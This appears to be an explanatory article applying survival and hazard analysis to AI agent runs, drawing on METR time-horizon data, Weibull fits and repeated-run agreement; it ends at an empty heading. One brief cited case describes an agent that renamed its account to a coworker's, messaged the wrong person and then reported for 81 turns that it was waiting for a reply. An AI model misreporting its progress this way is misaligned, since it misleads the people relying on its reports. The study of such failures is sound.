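# Does an AI agent become more likely to fail the longer it runs and the more context it accumulates?

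## What it would mean for an AI agent to wear out

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. At each step, the model takes in its instructions and a record of what has happened so far, then produces an action, such as running a command or sending an email. The program carries out the action, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. A run is one attempt by one agent, from the first step until it finishes, fails or is cut off, and the run's age is the number of steps it has taken. Developers now leave agents running for hundreds of steps, so it matters whether an agent at step 400 is more likely to fail than the same agent at step 40.

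Even if an agent doesn't wear out, long runs fail more often than short ones because they have more steps at which to fail. An agent with a 1% chance of failing at every step has slightly less than an even chance of getting through 69 steps, since 0.99^69 is about 0.4998, even though the last step is no riskier than the first. Wear-out means that the next step becomes riskier as the run goes on, as a bearing becomes more likely to fail as it wears. The risk per step could also fall during a run. If most of the risk comes from misreading the task at the start, an agent that has got past the start is less likely to fail at its next step than one that is just beginning.

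### The loop and the context window

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. The program assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. The model returns either a final message or a request to use a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder. If it requests a tool, the program runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, so each old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. Codex sends the whole history every time because its requests are stateless: the server does not rely on anything kept from the previous call. At step 300, the model therefore has access to information about step 3 only if that information is in the prompt or in a file it can open.

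The prompt therefore grows. *LLM-as-Code* (2026), a paper on the design of agent programs, estimates its size as roughly the number of steps times the average output per step. The limit is the context window, the most text a model can take in at one step, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* lists a window of 1 million tokens for most of its current Claude models and 200,000 for the others. Everything counts towards the window, including tool definitions, tool results and the model's new output. At 2,000 tokens per step, an agent would fill the smaller window in about 100 steps and the larger in about 500.

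At that point, or earlier if the designer has set a lower cap, the context has to be reduced. The crudest method is truncation, which drops the oldest history first. Codex instead compacts the history, replacing it with a shorter list of items once the token count passes a threshold. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes how the coding agent Claude Code does this. The model writes a summary that keeps design decisions and unresolved bugs, then continues from that summary and the five files the agent opened most recently. The same post describes keeping notes outside the context, as a Claude model did while playing the video game Pokémon. It kept tallies and maps in files over thousands of game steps and reread them each time its context was reset.

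These remedies have their own risks. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a search agent that lost four verified facts in a scheduled summary and then guessed. The paper also tracks a small model through repeated summaries on competition mathematics. The model's answer changed between right and wrong across a summary 2,495 times, including 1,009 changes from right to wrong. The summaries helped on balance, but any one of them could do harm, so the risk of failure at a given point in a run may depend on when the history was last summarized.

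Context fill, the number of tokens in the prompt at a given step, typically rises with run age until it reaches the cap. Truncation then keeps it roughly level, while compaction makes it repeatedly fall and climb again. Because age and fill rise together before the cap, comparing early steps with late ones cannot separate their effects. Long runs with small caps are especially useful for separating them, because they include many steps after the cap, when age keeps rising but fill no longer rises steadily with it.

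### Survival and hazard

Statisticians already have terms for describing ageing. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces them to nineteenth-century insurers. To use these terms, an analyst must first decide what counts as a failure. This is awkward for agents because a hazard rate, strictly speaking, describes the first failure of something that nobody repairs, whereas an agent can misread a file at one step and correct itself at the next. The analyst has to choose between counting the first error of any kind and counting the error from which the run never recovers.

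When an agent failed also depends on whether the failure is dated by its original fault or its visible symptom. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The median fault entered 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between fault and symptom was 67% of the run's length. Dating these failures by symptom would therefore make agents appear to break down late, even though the faults typically entered early. The gap is partly built in, because the protocol places the symptom at the final output or the end of the run. The annotations also came from a language model. Even so, a visible failure late in a run is weak evidence that its cause arose late.

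With those choices made, let T be the step at which a run fails. The survival curve S(t) is the probability that T is greater than t, that is, that the run gets past step t. The hazard h(t) is the probability that the run fails at step t, given that it has not failed before:

h(t) = Pr(T = t | T ≥ t)

To get past step t, a run must get past every step from 1 to t, so S(t) is the product of 1 − h(u) for u from 1 to t. The cumulative hazard H(t) is the sum of the hazards up to t. It can exceed 1, so it is not a probability.

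In continuous time, the hazard h(t) is a rate, equal to the density of failures at t divided by S(t), or equivalently to minus the slope of ln S(t). The cumulative hazard H(t) is the area under h from 0 to t, and S(t) = exp(−H(t)). The discrete and continuous versions nearly agree when hazards are small. For example, a 1% hazard at each of 69 steps gives a cumulative hazard of 0.69. The continuous formula then gives a survival probability of exp(−0.69) ≈ 0.502, while the exact discrete product, 0.99^69, is about 0.4998.

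### The Weibull shape

The simplest assumption is a constant hazard. Failure is then memoryless, meaning that the agent's chance of failing next does not depend on how far it has come, as with the decay of a radioactive atom. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed constant hazard as the baseline for agents, but measured age in the minutes a human would need for the work rather than in the agent's steps. Ord suggested that departures from the baseline, in either direction, might offer hints about what agents are doing wrong or right.

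The usual way to allow for such departures is the Weibull curve, which adds one number, the shape k:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

h(t) = (k/s) · (t/s)^(k−1)

Here s sets the time scale. Because the exponent is k − 1, the hazard falls with age if k is below 1, stays constant if k equals 1 and rises if k is above 1.

Suppose that half of all runs survive 100 steps. Then (100/s)^k = ln 2, and the curve simplifies to S(t) = 2^(−(t/100)^k). The chance that a run which has reached step 100 also reaches step 200 is S(200)/S(100), or 2^(−(2^k − 1)). Three values of k, all with the same median, give very different agents:

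| Shape k | Hazard at step 10 | Hazard at step 100 | Hazard at step 200 | Chance of reaching step 200 from step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.04% | 0.42% | 0.32% | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.69% | 0.69% | 0.69% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.14% | 1.39% | 2.77% | 0.125 |

A benchmark that reported only success at 100 steps would score these agents equally, but an operator should treat them differently. A fresh run has a 0.50 chance of surviving its first 100 steps. A run that has already reached step 100 has a 0.125 chance of surviving the next 100 when k is 2, and a 0.70 chance when k is 0.6. If the work can be handed over intact, replacing the old run at step 100 therefore greatly improves the odds when k is 2 and worsens them when k is 0.6.

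A fitted k is still hard to interpret. If some tasks are harder than others throughout, a difference that statisticians call frailty, runs on the harder tasks fail first and the pooled hazard falls even though no single run has become safer. A k above 1 is also ambiguous when age means the human time a task takes. Zhao (2026) points out in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the hazard could be rising within each task, or the difficulty of longer tasks could be growing faster than their human time. Distinguishing the two requires observing the same task at several lengths.

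### Counting failures without a formula

A Weibull hazard can only fall, stay level or rise over a product's whole life, but the failure rates of many manufactured products follow more than one of these patterns. NIST describes the "bathtub" curve, in which a high early failure rate drops, stays flat for a long time, and climbs again when parts wear out. An agent's failure rate could plausibly follow the same curve, or it could have two separate peaks, for example one at the start from misread instructions and another when truncation first removes those instructions from the prompt.

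The alternative is to count failures. In an invented example, we watch 40 runs for 250 steps, split into intervals of 50. For each interval, we divide the number of failures by the number of runs still at risk when it begins. The running sum of these fractions is the Nelson–Aalen estimate of the cumulative hazard.

| Steps | Runs at risk | Failures | Runs that left without failing | Failures ÷ at risk | Nelson–Aalen estimate |
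|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 40 | 8 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 51–100 | 30 | 3 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 101–150 | 25 | 1 | 4 | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| 151–200 | 20 | 2 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| 201–250 | 16 | 4 | 12 | 0.25 | 0.69 |

The values in the fifth column follow a bathtub curve, starting high, falling, and then rising again. A graph of the Nelson–Aalen estimate would rise steeply, flatten and steepen again, because its slope is the hazard. A Weibull curve fitted to the same table by maximum likelihood has a k of about 0.8, which could mislead a reader into thinking that the hazard declines slightly throughout. The fit puts the risk of failure in the last interval at about 11%, but a quarter of the runs at risk failed there.

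When the exact failure times are known, the grouping is unnecessary. Each failure adds 1/r to the sum, where r is the number of units still at risk, according to SAS's statistics software manual, *The RELIABILITY Procedure*. In its example of 16 machine windings, the first failure adds 1/16 and the second adds 1/15.

The runs in the fourth column are censored, meaning that they finished their task or hit a step limit before an observed failure. They count as at risk until they end, but not as failures. Discarding them would leave only the 18 runs that failed, and counting them as permanent successes would put the failure rate at 18 in 40, or 45%. Multiplying the interval survival rates instead (the Kaplan–Meier method) gives about 53% failed by step 250. *Time-to-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) censors conversations that are still correct after eight challenges from the user,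 and *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) censors agents at step 20. The method assumes that censored runs are no more or less likely to fail than the runs that continue. A fixed step limit meets that condition fairly well, but task completion may not, because easy tasks finish early and the hard ones that remain make the hazard seem to rise. Censoring also leaves fewer runs at late steps, where wear-out should show. NIST notes that precision depends more on the number of failures than on the number of runs. The last estimate is based on 4 failures among 16 runs, so one more failure would move it from 0.25 to 0.31.

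### Age, length or history

If a careful count shows that the hazard rises within runs, there are at least three possible explanations, and they call for different remedies.

The age hypothesis is that the risk of failure rises with the number of steps itself. This is hard to believe literally, because the model's weights ordinarily stay fixed during a run and, if its requests are stateless, the same prompt gives the same probability of each output at step 5 and at step 500. Any effect of age must therefore come through the task or the environment. Later steps may depend on more earlier results, and a folder or a set of accounts may have become harder to manage. In practice, the hypothesis covers any rise in risk that remains when the length and content of the prompt are held fixed.

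The context-length hypothesis is that an agent becomes more likely to fail as its current prompt gets longer, whatever the text contains. Engineers call this effect context rot. Anthropic's post on context engineering attributes it to the number of pairwise relations between tokens, which grows with the square of the length, and to training data in which short sequences are more common than long ones. According to the post, precision should decline gradually. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* recommends keeping the active context small for this reason, even when there is room left. A loss of recall in long prompts does not by itself establish that agents fail more often at the next step, because many steps need only recent information.

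Under the history hypothesis, past errors, false beliefs and unfinished business in the context make an agent more likely to fail. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls one form of this self-conditioning, in which a model that sees its own mistakes in the record becomes more likely to make further ones. Showing the model only its most recent turns reduced the effect, on a task where older turns were not needed. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a coworker for the location of some code. It renamed its own account to the coworker's name, sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Here the causal order is partly reversed, because the error made the run longer. Wang and colleagues also note that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty.

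The hypotheses make different predictions when the history changes but the work stays the same. Filling the prompt with irrelevant text should raise the hazard only if length matters. When truncation holds the prompt at a constant size, the hazard should level off if it depends on length but keep climbing if it depends on age. Compaction should always help if length is the cause. If old errors are the cause, it helps only when the summary leaves them out, and a summary can easily preserve the mistaken belief that a message has reached the right person. In ordinary runs, age, length and accumulated errors mostly grow together, which makes a regression on context size hard to interpret. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) therefore compares agents under natural, compressed and padded contexts over the same range of task lengths. The comparison is imperfect because compression shortens the prompt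 but may also remove something the agent still needs.

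## What success rates across short and long tasks can show

Much of the debate about whether agents become more likely to fail the longer they run rests on data that METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, collected to measure how quickly AI is improving. METR gives agents software tasks of very different lengths and records how often they succeed. Success rates fall as the tasks get longer. This decline is well documented, but it does not establish that an agent's risk of failure falls during a run. The decline seemed to show this by early 2026 because several analysts had treated it as a survival curve, with task length standing in for the time an agent had been running.

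### A logistic curve and a half-life

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks that take a skilled human anywhere from one second to 30 hours. They timed professionals on most of these tasks and ran each agent about eight times on each one, scoring every run as a success or a failure. For each agent, they then fitted a logistic curve to success against the logarithm of human time:

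p(t) = σ(β · (ln h − ln t)) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here σ(x) is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), t is the time the task takes a human, and β sets how steeply success falls. The parameter h is the agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. Statisticians call this curve log-logistic. The horizon was 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and 110 minutes for o3, released in 2025. Kwa and colleagues describe the fit as fairly good, apart from a jump in success rate between the tasks of under a minute and the longer ones, which come from a different collection.

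Ord proposed a simpler baseline curve for the same data. It assumes a constant hazard, meaning that an agent that hasn't yet failed is equally likely to fail in the next minute however long it has been running. The chance of success on a task of length t is then 2^(−t/h), where h is the 50% horizon, which acts as a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks completes a quarter of two-hour tasks. Ord attributed this pattern to long tasks being chains of subtasks that must all succeed, and to agents being poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

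If the hazard is constant, the 80% horizon should also be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in Ord's comparison, the measured horizons were 15 and 59 minutes. Their ratio is 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Comparing the curves by eye, Ord found that the exponential fitted some agents better than the log-logistic and others worse, with one parameter instead of two. The exponential fitted the human results less well. People succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours, so a constant hazard would leave about 0.4% success at 12 hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time.

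### Falling hazards and a near tie

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton made a formal comparison by fitting Weibull curves to METR's data. Zhao reports that the shape parameters were between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans. In February, Ord abandoned the constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* because the shape parameter was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have been decisive, since the Weibull curve includes the exponential as a special case and so can always fit at least as well. Newer models had lower hazards at all task lengths, but their shape parameters had hardly changed.

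METR's own curve already had a declining hazard. A log-logistic curve with β = 1 has a hazard of 1/(h + t), where h is the 50% horizon and t is the task length, so the hazard halves between the shortest tasks and tasks at the 50% horizon. The table compares three curves for an imaginary agent with a 50% horizon of two hours, using round parameters close to those that analysts have fitted.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on 8-hour tasks |
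|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 39 minutes | 104 seconds | 6% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 18 minutes | 6 seconds | 20% |
| Log-logistic, β = 1 | 30 minutes | 73 seconds | 20% |

The Weibull and log-logistic curves give the same success rate on eight-hour tasks, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of 12. The gap is wider in the fitted curves, where Ord reports that the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the log-logistic's. The log-logistic fits slightly better overall, but Ord leans towards the Weibull because it seems more plausible in advance. He considers the 99% horizon deeply uncertain.

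A later comparison also found that the Weibull and the standard logistic curves predicted results about equally well. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) left out one family of similar tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the remaining tasks and predicted the results on the omitted family. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all agents predicted best, which suggests that estimating a separate slope for each agent mostly adds noise. This evidence is therefore weak support for any claim that the risk of failure changes differently during a run for one agent than for another.

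More runs on the same tasks would not resolve this either. In a separate note on the method's limits, METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each bracket of task length, while the current suite has 228 in all. Grading errors would also have to be well below 1%. If errors in the tasks or their grading capped success at 98%, every model's estimated 99% horizon would be zero. The suite also has no tasks longer than 30 hours, and METR warns that its estimates above 16 hours are unreliable.

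### How constant hazards add up to a falling one

The analysts who fitted these curves agree, then, that the pooled hazard falls with task length. Frailty, the lasting difference in difficulty between tasks, could produce that fall on its own. Suppose that half of all tasks carry a constant hazard of 0.01 per human-minute and the other half a constant hazard of 0.10. No run on any task becomes safer or more dangerous as it goes on. The pooled hazard is

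h(t) = (0.01·e^(−0.01t) + 0.10·e^(−0.10t)) / (e^(−0.01t) + e^(−0.10t))

| Task length in human-minutes | Success on easier half | Success on harder half | Pooled success | Pooled hazard per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.055 |
| 10 | 90% | 37% | 64% | 0.036 |
| 30 | 74% | 5% | 40% | 0.016 |
| 60 | 55% | 0.2% | 28% | 0.010 |

At zero minutes, the pooled hazard is the average of 0.01 and 0.10. By 30 minutes, agents rarely complete the harder tasks, so 94% of the remaining successes come from the easier half and the pooled hazard is close to 0.01. A Weibull curve drawn through the success rates at 10 and 30 minutes would have a shape parameter of 0.65. That is within the range Hamilton found for leading models, although every hazard in the example is constant. Zhao got a similar fitted shape, 0.53, by simulating tasks with constant hazards and a continuous spread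 of rates.

Real tasks do differ in this way. METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5's chance of solving each task had been 50%, six runs would have given the same result every time on only one task in 32. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found the same pattern across 26 AI models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. In 83% of the sets of repeated runs, either all the runs succeeded or all failed. They calculated that this figure would be about 60% if runs were independent and the chance of success depended only on how long a task takes a human.

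Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. The human curve also pools people of different ability, whereas each agent has its own curve. The very low human shape parameter of 0.37 could therefore partly reflect differences between the people METR hired, so it is only weak evidence that a person who has got through the first hour is less likely to fail from then on than an agent at the same point.

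### What the curve rules out

Zhao has worked out how far this ambiguity extends. The first result concerns log-logistic curves with a slope β of at most 1. Any such curve is a weighted average of constant-hazard curves:

1 / (1 + (t/h)^β) = ∫ e^(−λt) μ(dλ), for 0 < β ≤ 1

Here λ is the hazard of a task, and μ is a probability distribution that describes how common each hazard is. If the hazards follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/h, averaging e^(−λt) over them gives h/(h + t), which is the log-logistic curve with β = 1. Weibull curves with a shape of at most 1 can also be written as averages of e^(−λt) over a distribution of hazards. A curve of this kind, however precisely METR measured it, would be compatible with a constant hazard within each task.

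The second result allows the hazard to change within tasks. In Zhao's model, each task has a frailty Z, which multiplies its hazard, and all tasks share a within-task shape k. The chance of success on a task of length t is exp(−Z·(t/s)^k), and the curve that analysts see is the average over all tasks:

S(t) = E[exp(−Z·(t/s)^k)]

Z can have any distribution, as long as it is the same at every task length. Under these conditions, some distribution of Z produces a log-logistic curve with slope β if and only if k ≥ β. For a Weibull curve with fitted shape κ, the condition is k ≥ κ. The pooled curve therefore sets a minimum for the within-task shape k but no maximum. Differences between tasks make the pooled hazard fall faster, or rise more slowly, than the hazard on an individual task, and we can't tell from the curve how large those differences are.

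The hazard can rise on every task and still fall in the pooled data. Suppose the fitted Weibull shape is 0.6, so the pooled hazard falls. Suppose also that every task has a shape of 1.2, so its own hazard rises, and that the factor Z scaling each task's hazard follows a Lévy distribution, which is very skewed. In suitable units, the average of exp(−uZ) over this distribution is exp(−√u). Setting u = (t/s)^1.2 gives a pooled curve of exp(−(t/s)^0.6), which matches the fitted curve.

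The Lévy distribution has an infinite mean, which no real set of tasks could have. Capping Z at a large enough value would make the mean finite and leave the curve practically unchanged over the lengths METR tests, because the extreme values of Z matter only for tasks so short that the agent would succeed at almost every other task of that length.

The bound is informative when the slope is above 1, because the within-task shape must then also be above 1. A log-logistic slope is above 1 exactly when the 80% horizon is more than a quarter of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.77 and 1. A slope below 1 is compatible with a falling, constant or rising hazard, and a slope of exactly 1 rules out only a falling hazard.

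Zhao's estimates for individual agents vary with the set of tasks. On METR's original release, the slope was 1.11 for GPT-5 and 1.07 for o3, which in this model would require a hazard that rises within tasks. On the expanded release, the slopes were about 0.79 and 0.90, which do not require a rising hazard. Zhao gives no confidence intervals for the slopes, so the difference may be noise. But it would be odd if adding tasks to the benchmark changed whether an agent becomes more likely to fail as it runs. Zhao then uses repeated runs of the same task, which contain information about k that the curve lacks.

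### Easy failures and badly timed tasks

Like differences in difficulty, a few failures on very easy tasks can lower the fitted shape. METR's note on modelling assumptions shows that these failures have a large effect. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on such tasks, so a handful of failures makes the whole curve shallower. METR tested this by changing Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the altered results were strictly better, the estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the fitted curve became much steeper.

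Failures on easy tasks could reflect a real risk early in a run. If an agent misreads a fixed share of instructions regardless of task length, a run that has got past the instructions is safer than one that has just started. But a few faulty or unusually confusing short tasks would flatten the success curve in the same way, even though an agent midway through a long task would then be no safer than at its start.

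Errors in the human times also flatten the curve. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. For tasks whose length METR estimated rather than timed, 80% of the estimates fall within a factor of four. Some tasks are therefore recorded as longer or shorter than they really are, which makes the difference in success rates between long and short tasks look smaller.

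METR tried to correct for this by adding more noise, measuring the effect and extrapolating back to no noise. For Claude Opus 4.6, the correction cut the Weibull estimate of the 50% horizon by 39%, to 6 hours 49 minutes, and raised the 80% horizon by 9%, to 1 hour 14 minutes. The Weibull shape, calculated from the ratio of the two horizons, rose from about 0.5 to 0.66. METR warns that the correction is very uncertain, but much of the apparent decline in hazard for this agent may come from noise in the measured task times.

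Even perfectly measured human time may be an uneven scale of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each task was for AI models and compared it with human time. Difficulty rose roughly with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but it was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so success barely drops there. One explanation is that METR's 30-minute tasks happen to be about as hard for AI as its 2-minute tasks. This is simpler than reading the curve as survival, which would mean that agents face almost no risk of failing between the second minute and the thirtieth and a renewed risk afterwards.

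### Whether a long task is a short one continued

All of these shapes describe how success changes from shorter tasks to longer ones. They also describe what happens during a run only if a task that takes a human t minutes behaves like the same failure process run for t minutes, which Zhao calls the prefix assumption. Under this assumption, the first 30 minutes of an eight-hour task carry the same risk as a complete 30-minute task of the same frailty. METR's data do not include any task at two lengths, so they cannot be used to test the assumption.

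The assumption is hard to accept because the tasks differ in kind as well as in length. One of the shortest in Kwa and colleagues' collection is to identify which of four files is a shell script, which takes a human three seconds. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task is to make a financial backtesting program 30 times faster by writing code for a graphics processor.

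METR avoids long tasks that are just short ones repeated. It would count 1,000 separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could work on them in parallel. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only given what came before. This choice is sensible for measuring ability, but it excludes the tasks for which the prefix assumption would be closest to true.

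If the assumption fails, the fitted shape could be wrong in either direction. Long tasks may contain long stretches of routine work, which would make them easy for their length and lower the shape. They may also require planning that short tasks don't, which would raise it. Task selection could also affect the fit. METR writes in its note on limitations that it mostly builds tasks that models cannot do yet but may be able to do in one or two years. This would tend to favour short tasks that are unusually hard for AI and long tasks that are unusually easy, and both would flatten the curve. METR acknowledges a possible selection bias but does not estimate its size.

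### Human minutes and the age of a run

The horizontal axis is also the wrong one for testing whether agents become more likely to fail as they run, because it measures how long a task takes a human. METR says that a time horizon is not how long an agent can work on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. An agent may write a program in one go that a person would build up over many small edits, so a task that takes a person two hours can be a short run for the agent. But an agent that gets stuck can spend hundreds of steps on a task that takes a person ten minutes.

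The number of steps per human-minute probably changes with the length and type of task, which would distort the Weibull shape even if everything else were right. For example, if the number of steps grew only as the square root of human time, plotting an agent's success against human-minutes would give a Weibull shape of 0.5 even if its hazard per step were constant. If the number of steps grew faster than human time, the same agent's hazard would appear to rise as the task went on.

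The curves also don't show when or how each run failed, because they use only the outcome of each run and the human time for the task. An agent that fails an eight-hour task by misreading the first instruction adds the same data point as one that works correctly for 400 steps and then deletes its own results. Kwa and colleagues sorted a sample of failed runs by cause. Of 31 failures by a November 2023 version of GPT-4, 12 involved repeating actions that had already failed, which suggests that the agent's own history kept it stuck. Only 2 of 32 failures by OpenAI's later model o1 were of this kind, while 16 came from giving up too early. These two kinds of failure call for different remedies.

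## What repeated runs of the same task add

METR runs each agent about eight times on each task, so its data show how often runs of the same task have the same outcome, as well as how often they succeed. Zhao uses this agreement between runs to estimate how the hazard changes within a task, which can't be determined from the success curve alone. For the strongest agents, most of the estimates suggest that the hazard rises. But this result depends on how METR obtained the human times, and a rising estimate doesn't necessarily mean that agents deteriorate as they run.

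### What agreement measures

Suppose an agent has a 50% success rate on tasks that take a human an hour. It might have a 50% chance on every task, or it might always complete half of the tasks and never complete the rest. Running each task once gives the same success rate in both cases. If each task is run twice, both runs succeed on about a quarter of the tasks in the first case and half in the second. Repeated runs therefore help show how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty.

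In practice, an agent's chance of success differs a lot from task to task. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites results from τ-bench, a benchmark of short tasks in which agents use tools and deal with a user. On its retail tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single attempts and in all of eight attempts 25% of the time. If it had a 61% chance on every task, it would succeed eight times in a row only about 2% of the time. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Tran-Truong and Le, 2026) treats this kind of gap as a sign of hidden differences in the conditions that runs face.

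A benchmark with only short tasks can show such differences, but not how risk changes with task length. METR's data include both the repeated runs and the wide range of task lengths that the method requires.

### Why a second run shifts the curve

In Zhao's model, each task has a frailty Z, and the chance of success on a task that takes a human t minutes is p = exp(−Z·(t/s)^k). If two runs of the task are independent, the chance that both succeed is p²:

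p² = exp(−2Z·(t/s)^k) = exp(−Z·(2^(1/k)·t/s)^k)

The last expression is the chance that a single run succeeds on a task with the same frailty that is 2^(1/k) times as long. Averaging over all tasks gives a relation between two curves that METR's data can estimate:

m₂(t) = S(2^(1/k)·t)

S(t) is the success rate of single runs, and m₂(t) is the rate at which two runs of the same task both succeed. On a log₂ axis, each unit is one doubling of human time, so multiplying t by 2^(1/k) shifts it by 1/k units. The curve for two successes is the single-run curve moved 1/k units to the left.

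Running a task twice doubles the cumulative hazard. If the hazard is constant, a single task must be twice as long to carry the same cumulative hazard, so the shift is exactly one doubling. If the hazard rises during the task, the single task can be less than twice as long because the added minutes are riskier than the earlier ones, and if the hazard falls, it must be more than twice as long.

If an agent's success follows a log-logistic curve with a slope of 0.8, two runs at its 50% horizon both succeed with probability 1/(1 + 2^(0.8/k)). Eight runs all succeed with probability 1/(1 + 8^(0.8/k)).

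| Within-task shape k | Hazard within a task | Shift 1/k, in doublings | Length of an equally risky single task | Both of two runs succeed | All of eight runs succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Falls | 1.25 | 2.38 times as long | 0.333 | 0.111 |
| 1 | Constant | 1 | 2 times as long | 0.365 | 0.159 |
| 2 | Rises | 0.5 | 1.41 times as long | 0.431 | 0.303 |

The single-run curve is the same in all three rows. More agreement between runs means that tasks differ more in difficulty. These differences flatten the pooled curve, so the hazard on each task must rise faster for the pooled slope to stay at 0.8. In the extreme case, where the agent either always or never solves a given task, the two curves coincide, the shift is zero and k is infinite.

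The differences between the rows are small. Telling 0.365 from 0.431 with reasonable confidence would take about 200 tasks at this length, with two runs per task. More runs per task help, and Zhao's estimates combine tasks of all lengths, but those estimates still have wide margins of error.

Inferring the hazard's direction does not require the Weibull formula. Zhao considers the average hazard from the start of a task to minute t, which is the cumulative hazard divided by t. If this average never rises as t grows, the two curves are at least one doubling apart everywhere. A distance reliably below one doubling would therefore rule out a hazard that is constant or falls throughout. It would not show that the hazard rises throughout, because a hazard that drops early and climbs later (a bathtub curve) could also produce it.

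### What METR's runs show

Zhao first fits METR's logistic curve to each agent's success rates, then calculates, for each task, the share of pairs of runs in which both succeeded. For example, an agent that succeeds in six of eight runs has 15 successful pairs out of 28, or 0.54. Zhao then fits a second logistic curve to these shares, keeping the slope of the first and shifting it only sideways. The distance between the two curves, in doublings, is the estimate of 1/k. The 95% intervals come from repeating the calculation on 1,000 random resamples of the task families.

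METR's original release has 170 tasks and 41,629 runs, and the expanded release has 228 tasks and 24,008 runs. After excluding agents with too few repeated tasks, Zhao was left with 33 agents from the original release and 20 from the expanded one. The releases share 155 tasks and 1,707 runs, so the expanded release is not an independent replication of the original.

Zhao varied the choice of tasks and their weights, which produced 626 intervals from all pairs of runs and another 43 from runs in different batches or on different days. None of these intervals lies entirely above one. Repeated runs therefore do not support the falling hazard that Hamilton's Weibull fits suggested, but they do not rule it out either, because many of the intervals extend both above and below one.

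The estimates are more informative for the strongest agents, which Zhao defines as those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes. When all pairs of runs are included, the interval lies entirely below one for all five of these agents in the original release and for nine of the ten in the expanded one. The stricter comparison uses only pairs of runs from different batches, which METR launched at different times. In the expanded release, only five of the ten agents had enough of these pairs.

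| Release | Agent | Estimate of 1/k from different batches | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | o4-mini | 0.375 | 0.198 to 0.762 |
| Original | o3 | 0.388 | 0.172 to 0.763 |
| Original | GPT-5 | 0.304 | 0.124 to 0.535 |
| Original | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.433 | 0.162 to 0.788 |
| Original | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.243 | 0.030 to 0.608 |
| Expanded | Claude 4 Opus | 0.673 | 0.368 to 1.189 |
| Expanded | o3 | 0.462 | 0.214 to 0.880 |
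| Expanded | GPT-5 | 0.446 | 0.226 to 0.818 |
| Expanded | GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.517 | 0.272 to 0.966 |
| Expanded | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.570 | 0.275 to 1.052 |

All five intervals in the original release and three of the five in the expanded release lie below 1. For o3 in the original release, the estimate corresponds to a k of about 2.6. Taken literally, that value means that doubling a task's length would multiply o3's cumulative hazard by about six. The success curves of o3 and GPT-5 in that release already suggested a rising hazard, because their slopes were above 1. Repeated runs add more information about the other three agents, whose curves were compatible with a constant or falling hazard.

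The result weakens when the analysis uses only tasks that people completed under timed conditions. Three of the five strong agents in the original release still have intervals below one, but none of the ten in the expanded release do. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no valid human timing for 29% of the expanded release's tasks. METR explains that a researcher estimated the times for these tasks because either nobody had attempted them or nobody who tried had completed them.

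Dropping the estimated tasks widens the intervals because it leaves less data, but it also moves the estimates of 1/k towards one. Across all 20 agents in the expanded release, the median increases from 0.66 to 0.78. With only the estimated tasks, the median is 0.98 for the 13 agents that have enough of them, which is almost exactly a constant hazard. The pooled median is therefore lower than the median for either kind of task. This comparison is rough because the groups of agents differ, but it suggests that mixing the two kinds of task may create part of the apparent rise in hazard.

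### Two other analyses of the same runs

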